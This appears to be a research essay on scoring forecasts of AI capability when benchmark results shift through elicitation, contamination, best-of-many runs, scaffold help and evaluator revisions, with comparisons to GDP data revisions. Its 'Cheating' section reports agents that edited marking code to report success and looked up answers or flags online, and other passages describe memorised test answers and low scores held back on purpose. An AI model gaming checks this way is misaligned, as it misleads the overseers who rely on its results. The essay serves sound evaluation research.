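Errors can grow when forecasters extend a trend. A forecaster who expects the recent growth of 1.6 times per release in the table of five models to continue will predict 8 × 1.6², or about 20 hours, for the second model after E. If the true pattern holds, that model's attainable time horizon will be 64 hours. The forecast is then too low by a factor of about 3, while the best results for model E were too low by a factor of 2. The forecast would be too low even if another weak test measured only 32 of the 64 hours.

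Forecasts about much larger questions can depend on a handful of such measurements. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He did so mainly because progress that year had been steady and not exceptionally fast. He had seen reasonable arguments that METR's time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but the horizons fell short of that.

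A reader asked whether this was too large a response to one model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt did not suggest that testers had under-elicited GPT-5, and METR's later comparison found no sign that GPT-5 would have done better in OpenAI's own scaffold. The case therefore shows how much can depend on measured time horizons, but it does not show that weak elicitation misled anyone. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the following two years. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, though METR has changed its tasks since he wrote.

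### Outcomes taken from published papers

Some forecasting questions have no leaderboard, such as whether AI could diagnose a certain disease or pass a certain law exam by a given date. A scorer may have to search academic papers for the answer, and these often test models much weaker than the best available.

In the September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models tested in published papers trailed the best ones available. They took papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. For each paper, they subtracted the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the most capable model tested from that of the best model available to the public on the test date. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between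 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year in this period, so the median gap is roughly ten months of progress. The gap widened by about 4 points with each year of publication.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which only 18.4% of the full texts stated. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor normally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If the delay is assumed to be 365 days, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, because fewer newer models were available at the time of testing. With no delay, it rises to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and had a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. These papers may not be typical, since 28% of papers in medicine gave a date, compared with 5% in programming.

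There is a second delay between the test and the paper's publication, so even a paper that used the best model of its day can be out of date by the time someone uses it to settle a forecast. Readers may not notice, because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. In nearly a thousand papers from 2025 and early 2026, the most capable model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, though most of these papers said only "ChatGPT" and Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume which version that meant.

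*Frontier Lag* measures a gap between models, not how much better the tested models would have done with a stronger scaffold or a larger budget. Gringras and Salahshoor give one illustration in which nine downgrades reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. However, six of those steps are estimates based on other comparisons, and the three measured steps also switch to a weaker model, so the total does not show how large the elicitation gap is for any one model.

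They also did not repeat any paper's experiment with a better model, so they do not know how many conclusions would change. They found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions had used models further behind the best than papers with positive ones. They did not examine forecasts, so their figures cannot give a miss rate m. A careful scorer would look for the strongest relevant result, not the median paper, and about 17% of the papers did test the best public model of the time. The risk is greatest for narrow questions with only one or two papers, since those papers may have tested an old model and not reported the settings that would show how hard anyone had tried to get good results from it.

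## Can a later, higher score be wrong?

A later, higher score can be wrong because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to ability. The model may have seen the answers, for example, or its testers may have reported only their luckiest run. The calculations about track records assumed instead that a test can miss an ability but never wrongly find one, which would make a model's highest score always the closest to the truth.

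### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a test's answers have reached a model before or during the test, usually through the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its 500 problems come from public software projects, whose code now includes the real fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

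Memory helps most when the tests are faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that require a function name not given in the problem. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that has never seen the real fixes should fail most of them, however good it is, so its score should level off at around 84%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 percentage points. On one of them, its written reasoning included, from memory, roughly when the software had gained an option that the tests required.

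The January 2026 results, between 74% and 81%, are below that level, although Opus 4.5 had memorised some fixes. Claude Opus 5 reached 97% by September. If the test covered all 500 problems, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed some of the missing details, but it probably remembered many of them. The weak forecast by Pimpale and colleagues may therefore have been less wrong than it appears when compared with the 97%.

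Contaminated training data cannot explain why the same frozen weights score higher later, because their training is over, but a scaffold can also leak answers. The official agent for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, includes solved examples in its prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the leaderboard's team spent about $1,000 running this agent before discovering that some of the examples were tasks from the test itself, and then discarded the results. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own runs of the agent, although they tested retail tasks and the leaked file covers airline tasks. Neither team measured how many points the leak added.

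### Scaffolds that fit only one test

A team that tries many scaffolds on one benchmark will keep whatever raises the score there. Some of those changes, such as a better file editor, should help elsewhere too, but others are overfitting, meaning they only suit that benchmark's answer format or typical tasks.

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, specialised scaffolds outscored the general one when both used the same models in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified. These gains count toward a forecast about those benchmarks. They are weaker evidence for a forecast about programming in general, because the team did not test whether the specialised scaffolds also help on similar tasks from other sources.

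The leaderboard seemed to show the same pattern on TAU-bench's airline tasks, where the general scaffold trailed by 13 points on tasks involving the database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced this gap to the marking software, which marks an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so the software marked only 51% of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures.

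Liu applied the benchmark's own marking rule to the remaining attempts without rerunning any agents. The general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. The later, higher score was the better one, although nobody had improved the elicitation. Part of the gain required little ability, because an agent passes many of these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

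### The best of many runs

A single run only estimates a model's average score and may be too high or too low. If testers run the same test many times and report only the highest score, that score tends to overstate the average because it partly reflects luck.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 tasks. A model always solves 20 of them, never solves another 20, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. This is similar to how GPT-5 did on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, where it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The model in the example solves 30 tasks on average, or 50%. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number of solved tasks varies between runs, is

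√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.24 tasks, or 3.7 percentage points

The highest of n independent runs will then average about

50 + cₙ × 3.7 percent

where cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table also shows a benchmark with ten times as many tasks in the same proportions.

| Runs | Expected best score, 60 tasks | Expected best score, 600 tasks |
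|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 52% | 51% |
| 10 | 56% | 52% |
| 100 | 59% | 53% |

The same thing happens if ten teams with equally good scaffolds each submit one run and readers look only at the top score. On a small benchmark, the top score can rise by several points without any progress.

Zhang and colleagues saw how large this variation can be when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 retail tasks in the same scaffold. It scored 73% the first time and 87% the second, because two tasks changed from failures to successes. Anyone who saw only the scores might think a better prompt had caused the increase. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* says its team could afford only single runs for most of its evaluations.

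If a system writes many answers to each question and chooses one before seeing the marks, that is elicitation, because a user can do the same with a new question. Picking the run with the best score is not elicitation. To get a fair estimate, testers can try many scaffolds, choose the best one, and report only new runs with it.

### Cheating

A marking rule can only approximate what testers want, so a model may satisfy the rule without doing the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluators. In programming tests, agents looked up later versions of the code in the project's history. Some agents changed the marking code to report success whatever they had done. Others found blog posts containing the flags for hacking exercises. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team found eight cases in which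 agents looked up the answers to a web research benchmark online.

Better elicitation can create more opportunities to cheat. A web browser helps a model do research but also gives it access to published answers, and a larger token budget gives it more time to find weaknesses in the marking. When a score jumps after testers add a browser, they have to read the runs to find out how much of the gain is real. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the marks.

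Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on 12 of them. Counting those 12 as failures gives 48%, but the model might have solved some of them if it had been unable to cheat, so its score without cheating would be between 48% and 60%. Reporting both figures shows how much of the result depends on the disputed runs, and rerunning the 12 tasks with the loophole closed would narrow the range. A prediction that the model would score at least 45% is correct anywhere in that range, but a prediction of at least 55% can't be scored yet.

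Inspection can also raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues report a marking error that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on METR's tasks by 16%, and an overly strict rule on CORE-Bench that understated Opus 4.5's by 17%. Reviewers who check only the successes will find false passes but miss false failures, so the corrected score will be biased downwards.

### Human help inside the scaffold

A scaffold's author can also do part of the task for the model. Huang and Yang did this at first by giving hints on two Olympiad problems, but their result held without the hints.

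ComtradeBench is a more extreme case. The agent has to collect trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned data. Kimi and Claude, models from different companies, both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues found that the scaffold was doing nearly all of the task, including repeating failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the results. The marking hid this because it checked only the format of the submission and the agent's own description of it, so invented records scored as high as correct ones.

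Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, changing both the scaffold and the marking. All seven tied under either marking rule when the original scaffold did the work for them. When the models had to do the work themselves and the new rule compared their data with the true records, four got perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero.

Defining attainable capability as the best result from any protocol within the effort limit leaves a gap, because a prompt that contains all the answers is also a protocol and takes very little effort. A forecast about a model's own ability therefore has to exclude answers and task-specific instructions that do the difficult part. General advice, such as telling the model to check its work, can remain. The boundary is sometimes unclear, so it helps to decide in advance whether hints like Huang and Yang's are allowed.

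### Revisions by the evaluator

Even without a new run, an evaluator can change a published result by changing the tasks or the analysis. METR introduced a new set of tasks for its time horizons in January 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, which was too short for rapidly improving models. The change lowered the results for two old models and raised them for two new ones:

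| Model | Change in time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −57% |
| GPT-5 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, so a prediction that it would exceed three hours went from wrong to right, although nobody had found a better way to use the model. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for the November version of GPT-4, so the ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to GPT-4's grew by a factor of 3.6. The longer tasks probably give a better estimate for strong models, but a time horizon always depends on which tasks the test includes.

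In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. METR models the probability that an AI completes a task that takes a person time t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software fitted h and β to the results but also penalised large values of β, which made the curves too flat. Few tasks were long enough to make the strongest models fail often, and for these models a flatter curve fell to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so some of the earlier, higher results were wrong.

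METR then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a corrected time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Using only private tasks reduced the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

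In another test, METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Yet the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Better elicitation on short tasks could therefore lower a published time horizon.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the longest tasks in the set, which makes strong models look better than they are. METR (2026) roughly estimates that correcting this would cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%, but warns against relying on these figures. By contrast, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%, because METR normally averages only the times of people who succeeded. A forecast about time horizons should therefore name the version of both the tasks and the analysis.

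Re-marking old runs with updated software can introduce new errors. Liu re-marked four saved files from τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. The new software failed to recognise the type of run and left out some of the tools the agent had used. It still produced a result, but wrongly lowered the scores by 59 to 82 points.

### Checks on a claimed gain

Fresh tasks are the best check for contamination and overfitting. Testers should run both the old and the new scaffold on them and compare the gains, because the fresh tasks may be harder than the original ones. Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's score from 50% to 70% on the original benchmark, but only from 45% to 49% on fresh tasks. Then only 4 of the 20 points carried over. MathArena tested Huang and Yang's code this way and found a large gain on a newer contest.

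Testers can get new tasks without a new competition. ComtradeBench can generate fresh data from a random starting number, which makes exact answers harder to memorise. OpenAI has asked specialists to write tasks privately. Private tasks are less likely to leak but harder for outsiders to check for faults.

Running the same scaffold on older models helps show where a gain came from. If a model trained before the benchmark's answers became public also improves, memorised answers cannot explain its gain, unless the scaffold leaks them. If only the newest model improves, it may be better at using the scaffold or may have seen the answers, so testers still need fresh tasks to tell which. Testers can also run the scaffold without a model. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass 5 of the 115 retail tasks in TAU-bench.

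Publishing the runs lets outsiders find mistakes that they could not find from the scores alone. Liu found the errors on two leaderboards from public files in a few days, without running an agent. The maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard confirmed the errors on their site within five weeks and added warnings, but did not change the archived results. Run records can also contain errors. In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions included steps that the marking software had taken to work out the correct outcome. Liu recommends labelling who took each action, reporting what share of attempts the software marked, and publishing the differences when a new version changes old results.

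Having another team repeat the test helps to detect lucky runs and mistakes in the original setup. The second team needs the same model version, which a matching name doesn't guarantee. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes how the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with an updated version under the same name on the day the update came out. An exact repetition will reproduce a score inflated by memorised answers or hints in the scaffold, so the second team should also test the claimed gain on tasks of its own.

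## When should a prediction be scored?

A scorer who has checked a later result still has to decide whether it came too late to count. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a new model will score at least 60% on a benchmark, and a sceptic gives 30%. On release day the model gets 48% under a standard protocol. One outside team gets 57% from it after three months, and another gets 66% after nine. After eighteen months a third team reports 70%, but this result is suspect because the team tuned its scaffold on the benchmark's own tasks and has not published the runs.

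The table compares five scoring rules, with two lengths for the fixed window. The last two columns give Brier scores, so lower is better.

| When to score | Deciding result | Outcome | Forecaster (70%) | Sceptic (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release day, fixed protocol | 48% | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Best credible result within six months | 57% | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Best credible result within twelve months | 66% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
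| Best result ever | 66% | Open until month nine, then yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Release day, six months and twelve months | 48%, 57%, 66% | No, no, yes | 0.49, 0.49, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.49 |
| Weak and strong figures separately | 48% and 66% | No and yes | Needs two forecasts | Needs two forecasts |

The model and the evidence are the same in every row, but the forecaster looks better in some and the sceptic in others.

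### On release day

Scoring on release day gives an answer within days or weeks, so forecasters can learn from one model before they predict the next. If testers use the same protocol for every model, the results are easy to compare. Repeating the test four times and averaging the scores halves the error due to chance.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because a scaffold that suits one company's model may hold back another's. Developers can also train their models for a protocol they know in advance. A developer that wants a low score, perhaps because its model is close to a danger threshold, can wait until after the test to release a better scaffold.

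A release-day score is the right measure for a company deciding that week whether to switch to the new model. It is much less useful for judging risk, because an attacker can keep looking for better methods long after release.

### After a fixed window

A window between release and scoring gives outsiders time to find what the first testers missed. Six months was about long enough for Huang and Yang to get five Olympiad proofs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Toolformer came out two years after the model it was built on. A longer window therefore includes more of the gains, but no fixed length includes them all. The scorer has to choose the length in advance, because scoring at twelve months instead of six reverses the outcome in the example.

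Scoring a prediction later means forecasters wait longer for feedback. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures indicate, they grow about tenfold in a year. By the time a forecaster learns the outcome of a twelve-month question, the best models may be very different from the model the question was about.

Before accepting the best of many results, the scorer should ask for a new run of the winning setup. The rule should name in advance who will judge which results are credible. People with a stake in the outcome can exploit the deadline. A team that has bet on "no" could hold back a success until after the deadline, and one that has bet on "yes" could publish an unchecked result the day before it. The scorer can prevent this rush to publish by requiring only that the run finish before the deadline and allowing another month or two to check it.

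If predictions are scored the same number of months after each model's release, popular models will have had more testing by then because more people work on them. This rule suits models that stay on the developer's servers, where the company can review its safeguards every six or twelve months.

### Whenever the best result arrives

Leaving the question open comes closest to measuring attainable capability. Attainable capability matters most for models with published weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if somebody finds a dangerous use three years later.

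If scoring stays open to later test results, a "no" is never final, so someone who correctly predicted that a model would lack a capability never gets credit. Comparisons between models are also skewed, because people have had longer to find what the older ones can do.

In the example, the suspect 70% makes no difference because the 66% has already settled the question. If the forecast had been for at least 68%, the outcome would depend on the suspect scaffold, and the scorer would need someone to test it on fresh tasks when the model was already a year and a half old. The rule should also let the scorer reopen the question if reviewers later find that the 66% came from leaked answers.

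Someone who bets on "yes" has an incentive to pay for better scaffolds, which can lead to useful discoveries, but someone who bets on "no" has no similar incentive because further failures would not settle the question.

### At several dates

A scorer can avoid choosing a single date by publishing the outcome at release, after six months and after twelve. Forecasters should then give a separate probability for each date. Suppose somebody says there is a 20% chance of reaching 60% on release day, 45% within six months and 70% within a year. The outcomes are "no", "no" and "yes", so the average score is

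(0.20² + 0.45² + 0.30²) / 3 = 0.11

Someone who says 70% for all three dates averages 0.36. The first forecaster scores better for knowing that better results take time. If release-day results still count when the best result is taken at a later date, the probabilities should never fall from one date to the next.

But averages can mislead because they depend on which dates the scorer picks. With the three dates above, the sceptic who always says 30% averages 0.22 and beats the forecaster who always says 70%. Adding outcomes at eighteen and twenty-four months, both "yes", raises the sceptic's average to 0.33 and lowers the forecaster's to 0.25, so the forecaster wins. Publishing the score for each date avoids this but lets people quote whichever one makes them look best. Naming one date in advance as the main one limits such selective quoting.

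Three scores for one model, taken at different dates, count for less than one score for each of three models, because a result that meets the target at six months normally meets it at every later date too.

### Two forecasts instead of one

Forecasters can also predict both the result under a plain, fixed protocol and the best result anyone will get, as Pimpale and colleagues did. In the example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that the model reaches 60% under the plain protocol and a 75% chance that someone gets it to 60% within a year. These forecasts score 0.04 and 0.0625.

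Scoring the plain result and the best result separately shows what kind of mistake a forecaster made. Someone who predicts the plain result well but the best result badly has misjudged how much elicitation would add. If both forecasts are far too low, the forecaster probably underestimated the model itself. Forecasters get feedback sooner from the plain result, but the best result is more relevant to risk.

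Scoring a prediction against the best result still requires a scoring date, so this approach works only when combined with a window or a series of dates. Best results are also harder to compare over time. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that in their strong forecast, the scaffold almost always differs from one data point to the next.

### How economists score forecasts when the figures change

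For decades, economic forecasters have predicted figures that are revised after they are published. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first figure for gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, about a month after each quarter ends. Many records are still missing then, so the bureau revises the figure over the next few months and usually again in each of the next three summers. About every five years it also makes a "benchmark revision", which can change the definitions as well as the data.

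Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened On the Way to the Data Bank*, follow the growth rate for the first quarter of 1977 through these changes. The first figure was 5.2%. It rose to 8.9% by 1979 and to 9.6% after a benchmark revision in late 1980, then fell in several steps to 5.0% by 2000. A forecast of 5% would have been off by 0.2 points in 1977, off by 4.6 points after the 1980 revision, and exactly right in 2000.

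To keep track of such changes, Croushore and Stark built a real-time data set at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Each snapshot, called a vintage, contains the figures an economist could have seen on a given date. The vintages start in November 1965 and are three months apart. They and their assistants typed in most of the numbers from old printed reports. When they were unsure whether a figure had been public by a certain date, they left it out until they could confirm it.

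The vintages let researchers test a forecasting method on the data available at the time. Croushore and Stark ran a simple model on the data as it stood in May 1975, and it predicted that output would shrink by 3.0% over the next year. With the revised data for the same period, it predicted growth of 1.3%. A researcher with only the revised data would have been judging a forecast nobody could have made in 1975.

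*Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) describes a failure of the US government's index of leading indicators, which was supposed to warn of recessions. In September 1974, the index still gave no sign of the recession that had begun ten months earlier. The government then changed how it calculated the index, and the revised version appears to predict that recession well. Using the revised version to judge the index would therefore overstate how well it worked at the time. The same mistake is possible with AI leaderboards, so a researcher who tests a forecasting method on past models should leave out any scores obtained after the date of the forecast.

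### First figures and later figures

The *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, run by the Philadelphia Fed since 1990, has collected economists' predictions every quarter since 1968. In *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (2010) scored its predictions for 1985 to 2007 against five versions of the official data. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for predictions of GDP growth in the quarter in which they were made.

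| Version of the official figure | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 |
| Latest available to Stark | 1.92 |

The same predictions look about a third worse when scored against the later figures. This does not happen with every variable. The error for inflation stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 points, and the error for consumer spending generally fell as the data improved.

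Stark also compared the survey with simple statistical models. When the survey beat a model on one version of the data, it usually did so on the others too, though sometimes by less. For GDP growth in the current quarter, the survey's error was nearly 20% lower than the models' when scored against the first release, but this lead shrank considerably on later versions. Revisions therefore affected the forecasters' absolute scores more than their ranking.

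That result is reassuring for economists, but it may not hold for AI. Better elicitation moves most outcomes in the same direction, so it can reverse a ranking, as it does for the forecaster and the sceptic.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* lists each prediction beside five versions of the outcome, and users choose which version to compare it with. This is the economic equivalent of publishing a prediction's scores at several dates.

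Economists disagree about which version of a figure to score forecasts against. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, writes that there is no right answer, because the revisions may never end, but he makes a case for the last figure before a benchmark revision. By then the bureau has collected more data but is still measuring what the forecasters were trying to predict. Someone forecasting GDP in 1971 could hardly have known that in 2013 the government would start counting intellectual property products as part of output.

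AI benchmarks change in a similar way. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a major update of FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In 2025, when the benchmark still contained those errors, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues) asked experts how well AI would do on it by 2030, and the median answer was 75%.

Economists faced the same difficulty in 1996, when the government changed how it adjusts GDP for prices. Forecasters had predicted figures under the old method, but the government would report those periods only under the new one. AI testers have an advantage because they can keep the old problems and run a new model on both versions of the test.

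### Which figure were the forecasters predicting?

Clements (2017), in *Do forecasters target first or later releases of national accounts data?*, tried to work out which release economists were trying to forecast. This is possible only if revisions are partly predictable. If they are not, the best forecast of the first figure is also the best forecast of the later one, so nobody can tell from the forecast which figure the economist was targeting.

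For four of the five variables he studied, he found that about a fifth of individual forecasters gave some weight to later figures. The evidence was weak, partly because the revisions were hard to predict, and for GDP growth he found little sign that forecasters considered anything beyond the first release. Still, he notes that forecasters may sometimes appear to disagree because they are predicting different things.

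This confusion is likely to be worse for AI, where everyone can expect the best result to rise after release. Two people who agree completely about a model could still give very different answers if one predicts the release-day score and the other predicts the best score a year later. If a survey does not specify the date, their answers would look like a disagreement about AI.

### What is different about AI

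Revisions can move a GDP figure up or down, but the best result recorded for a model can only rise, unless somebody finds a fault in an earlier one. Waiting longer to score a prediction therefore makes a GDP figure more complete without favouring high or low forecasts, but it makes a "yes" more likely for every prediction that an AI model will reach a given result.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis also revises its GDP figures on a schedule, so when a figure stays the same, economists know that somebody has looked at new data. No organisation has the job of retesting every AI model with better methods. If a model's best score stays at 57% for a year, people may have tried hard to raise it and failed, or nobody may have tried.

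Most models on some agent leaderboards have been tried in only one scaffold. Hardy and colleagues list 24 models and two scaffolds for a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so 22 of the models ran in just one. On USACO, a competitive programming benchmark, 12 of 13 models ran in just one scaffold. These figures count different reasoning settings as separate models, and they cover one group of leaderboards, so people may have tried other combinations elsewhere.

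Interest tends to fall further once a successor arrives, because a team that wants the highest score will switch to the newer model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be an example. Its best listed result on SWE-bench Verified is still EPAM's 62.8% from February 2025, the month Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. We can't tell from the record whether that score was close to the older model's limit or people stopped working on it.

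Windows of the same length can give models different amounts of testing, because testers may move on when a successor is released. Claude Opus 4.6 came about three months after Opus 4.5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet came about eight months after the first version of 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4.5 would be outdated for most of a twelve-month window. In the invented example, if a successor had come out in month five, the second team might have worked on that instead. The best score would then have stayed at 57%, and the sceptic would have won because of the company's release schedule.

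Companies also withdraw old models from sale. Outsiders can then test a model only if its weights are public, so they may never learn the limit of what it can do. A scorer could reduce this problem by paying a team to spend a fixed amount of effort on each model six and twelve months after its release, even if a better model is available. Reporting how many serious attempts people made would also help readers interpret a low score.

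### Settling "can" before "cannot"

A scorer could accept a "yes" as soon as somebody demonstrates the ability but keep every "no" provisional, because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model does something in March, the scorer has no reason to wait until December to record that it can.

Scoring only the settled questions favours people who predict high. Suppose there are 100 questions, and after a year 40 have a confirmed "yes" while the rest are still open. On the settled questions alone, somebody who said 100% to everything gets a perfect score of 0, while somebody who said 60% gets 0.16. Counting the open questions as provisional "no" outcomes changes these scores to 0.60 and 0.28.

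The scorer can therefore announce a "yes" early, but should add it to track records only on a fixed date, together with the provisional "no" outcomes. If any "no" later becomes a "yes", the scorer can publish a revised record alongside the first.

Even then, every later change will help the people who predicted high. That is fair if the early tests missed abilities, since it corrects an error that had hurt the same people, but not if the new successes come from leaked answers or lucky runs. The case for settling "yes" early therefore depends on checking successes as carefully as failures.

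Sceptics also need a way to win. Both sides could agree in advance to treat "no" as final once a named team has spent a stated budget trying to demonstrate the capability without success.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a one-way rule in a late 2025 survey that asked experts to predict the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, gives median predictions of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time and later scores might be lower, but the institute explained that the question would still resolve at 33% or more.

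The low forecasts for 2026 were therefore already wrong, but a forecast of 60% could not be proved wrong until the year ended. The experts did underestimate progress under the terms of this question, but checking such a question early can reveal only forecasts that were too low.

The 33% is also an imprecise figure. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If we treat these as a random sample of similar problems, the standard error is

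√(0.33 × 0.67 / 15) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points. A score of 20% on the next set would not be surprising, but under this rule it would not change the outcome.

### The wording of real questions

Forecasting platforms usually specify the date more clearly than the method. Manifold's question *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* counts the best average accuracy that any "fully-automated computer method" achieves, provided that a credible report appears before January 1, 2026. It does not specify the scaffold or the cost. Because the deadline applies to the report, a system that reached 31% in December would not count if its developers announced the result in January.

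The result can depend heavily on whether repeated attempts count. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the best single run had scored 29%, just short of Manifold's threshold, while 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. A question about average accuracy should exclude the 57%, because that figure combines successes from many runs and nobody had a system that could pick out the correct answers. But a scaffold that ran several models and chose one answer per problem would be fully automated, and its score could fall anywhere between the two figures.

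People traded in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* while they still disagreed about what the question meant. The market was based on a forecasting survey by the group AI Digest. One trader thought a single model might reach 70% without retries if somebody spent enough on it. Another answered that the figure for all runs combined was only 57%, and a third asked which leaderboard would decide the outcome.

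Results went above the answer ranges in an earlier version of the market, so Manifold opened a new market with higher ranges and promised to do the same wherever AI exceeded expectations. A trader also asked what would happen if Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to the official benchmark. Naming the benchmark version in the question avoids that uncertainty.

Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* lists a ban on tools as one reason to expect a lower chance. Manifold's wording, "any fully-automated computer method", seems to allow tools, so forecasts on the two sites may not be comparable even for the same benchmark and deadline. The Metaculus question resolved as "no", and the highest result mentioned there was 49%, so the details of the method probably made no difference. Loose wording causes the most trouble when a result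 is close to the threshold.

Expert surveys sometimes include questions that don't rely on benchmarks. Besides their FrontierMath question, Murphy and colleagues asked panellists to predict which of three descriptions of AI progress the panel would choose at the end of 2030. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress and 28% to "slow". The question specifies the date and the judges but no test protocol. The panel can therefore consider abilities that people discover long after a model's release, but its choice depends on what the panellists have noticed and how they interpret the descriptions.

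A more precise question for the invented example might read: "Will a fully automated system using this dated version of the model, with its weights unchanged, score at least 60% on version 2 of the benchmark, submitting one answer and spending at most $20 per task, in a run that finishes within twelve months of release?" The question would also need to name who checks the run. But many published results would not qualify, because they leave out the cost or the model version, so the scorer might have to pay for a test.
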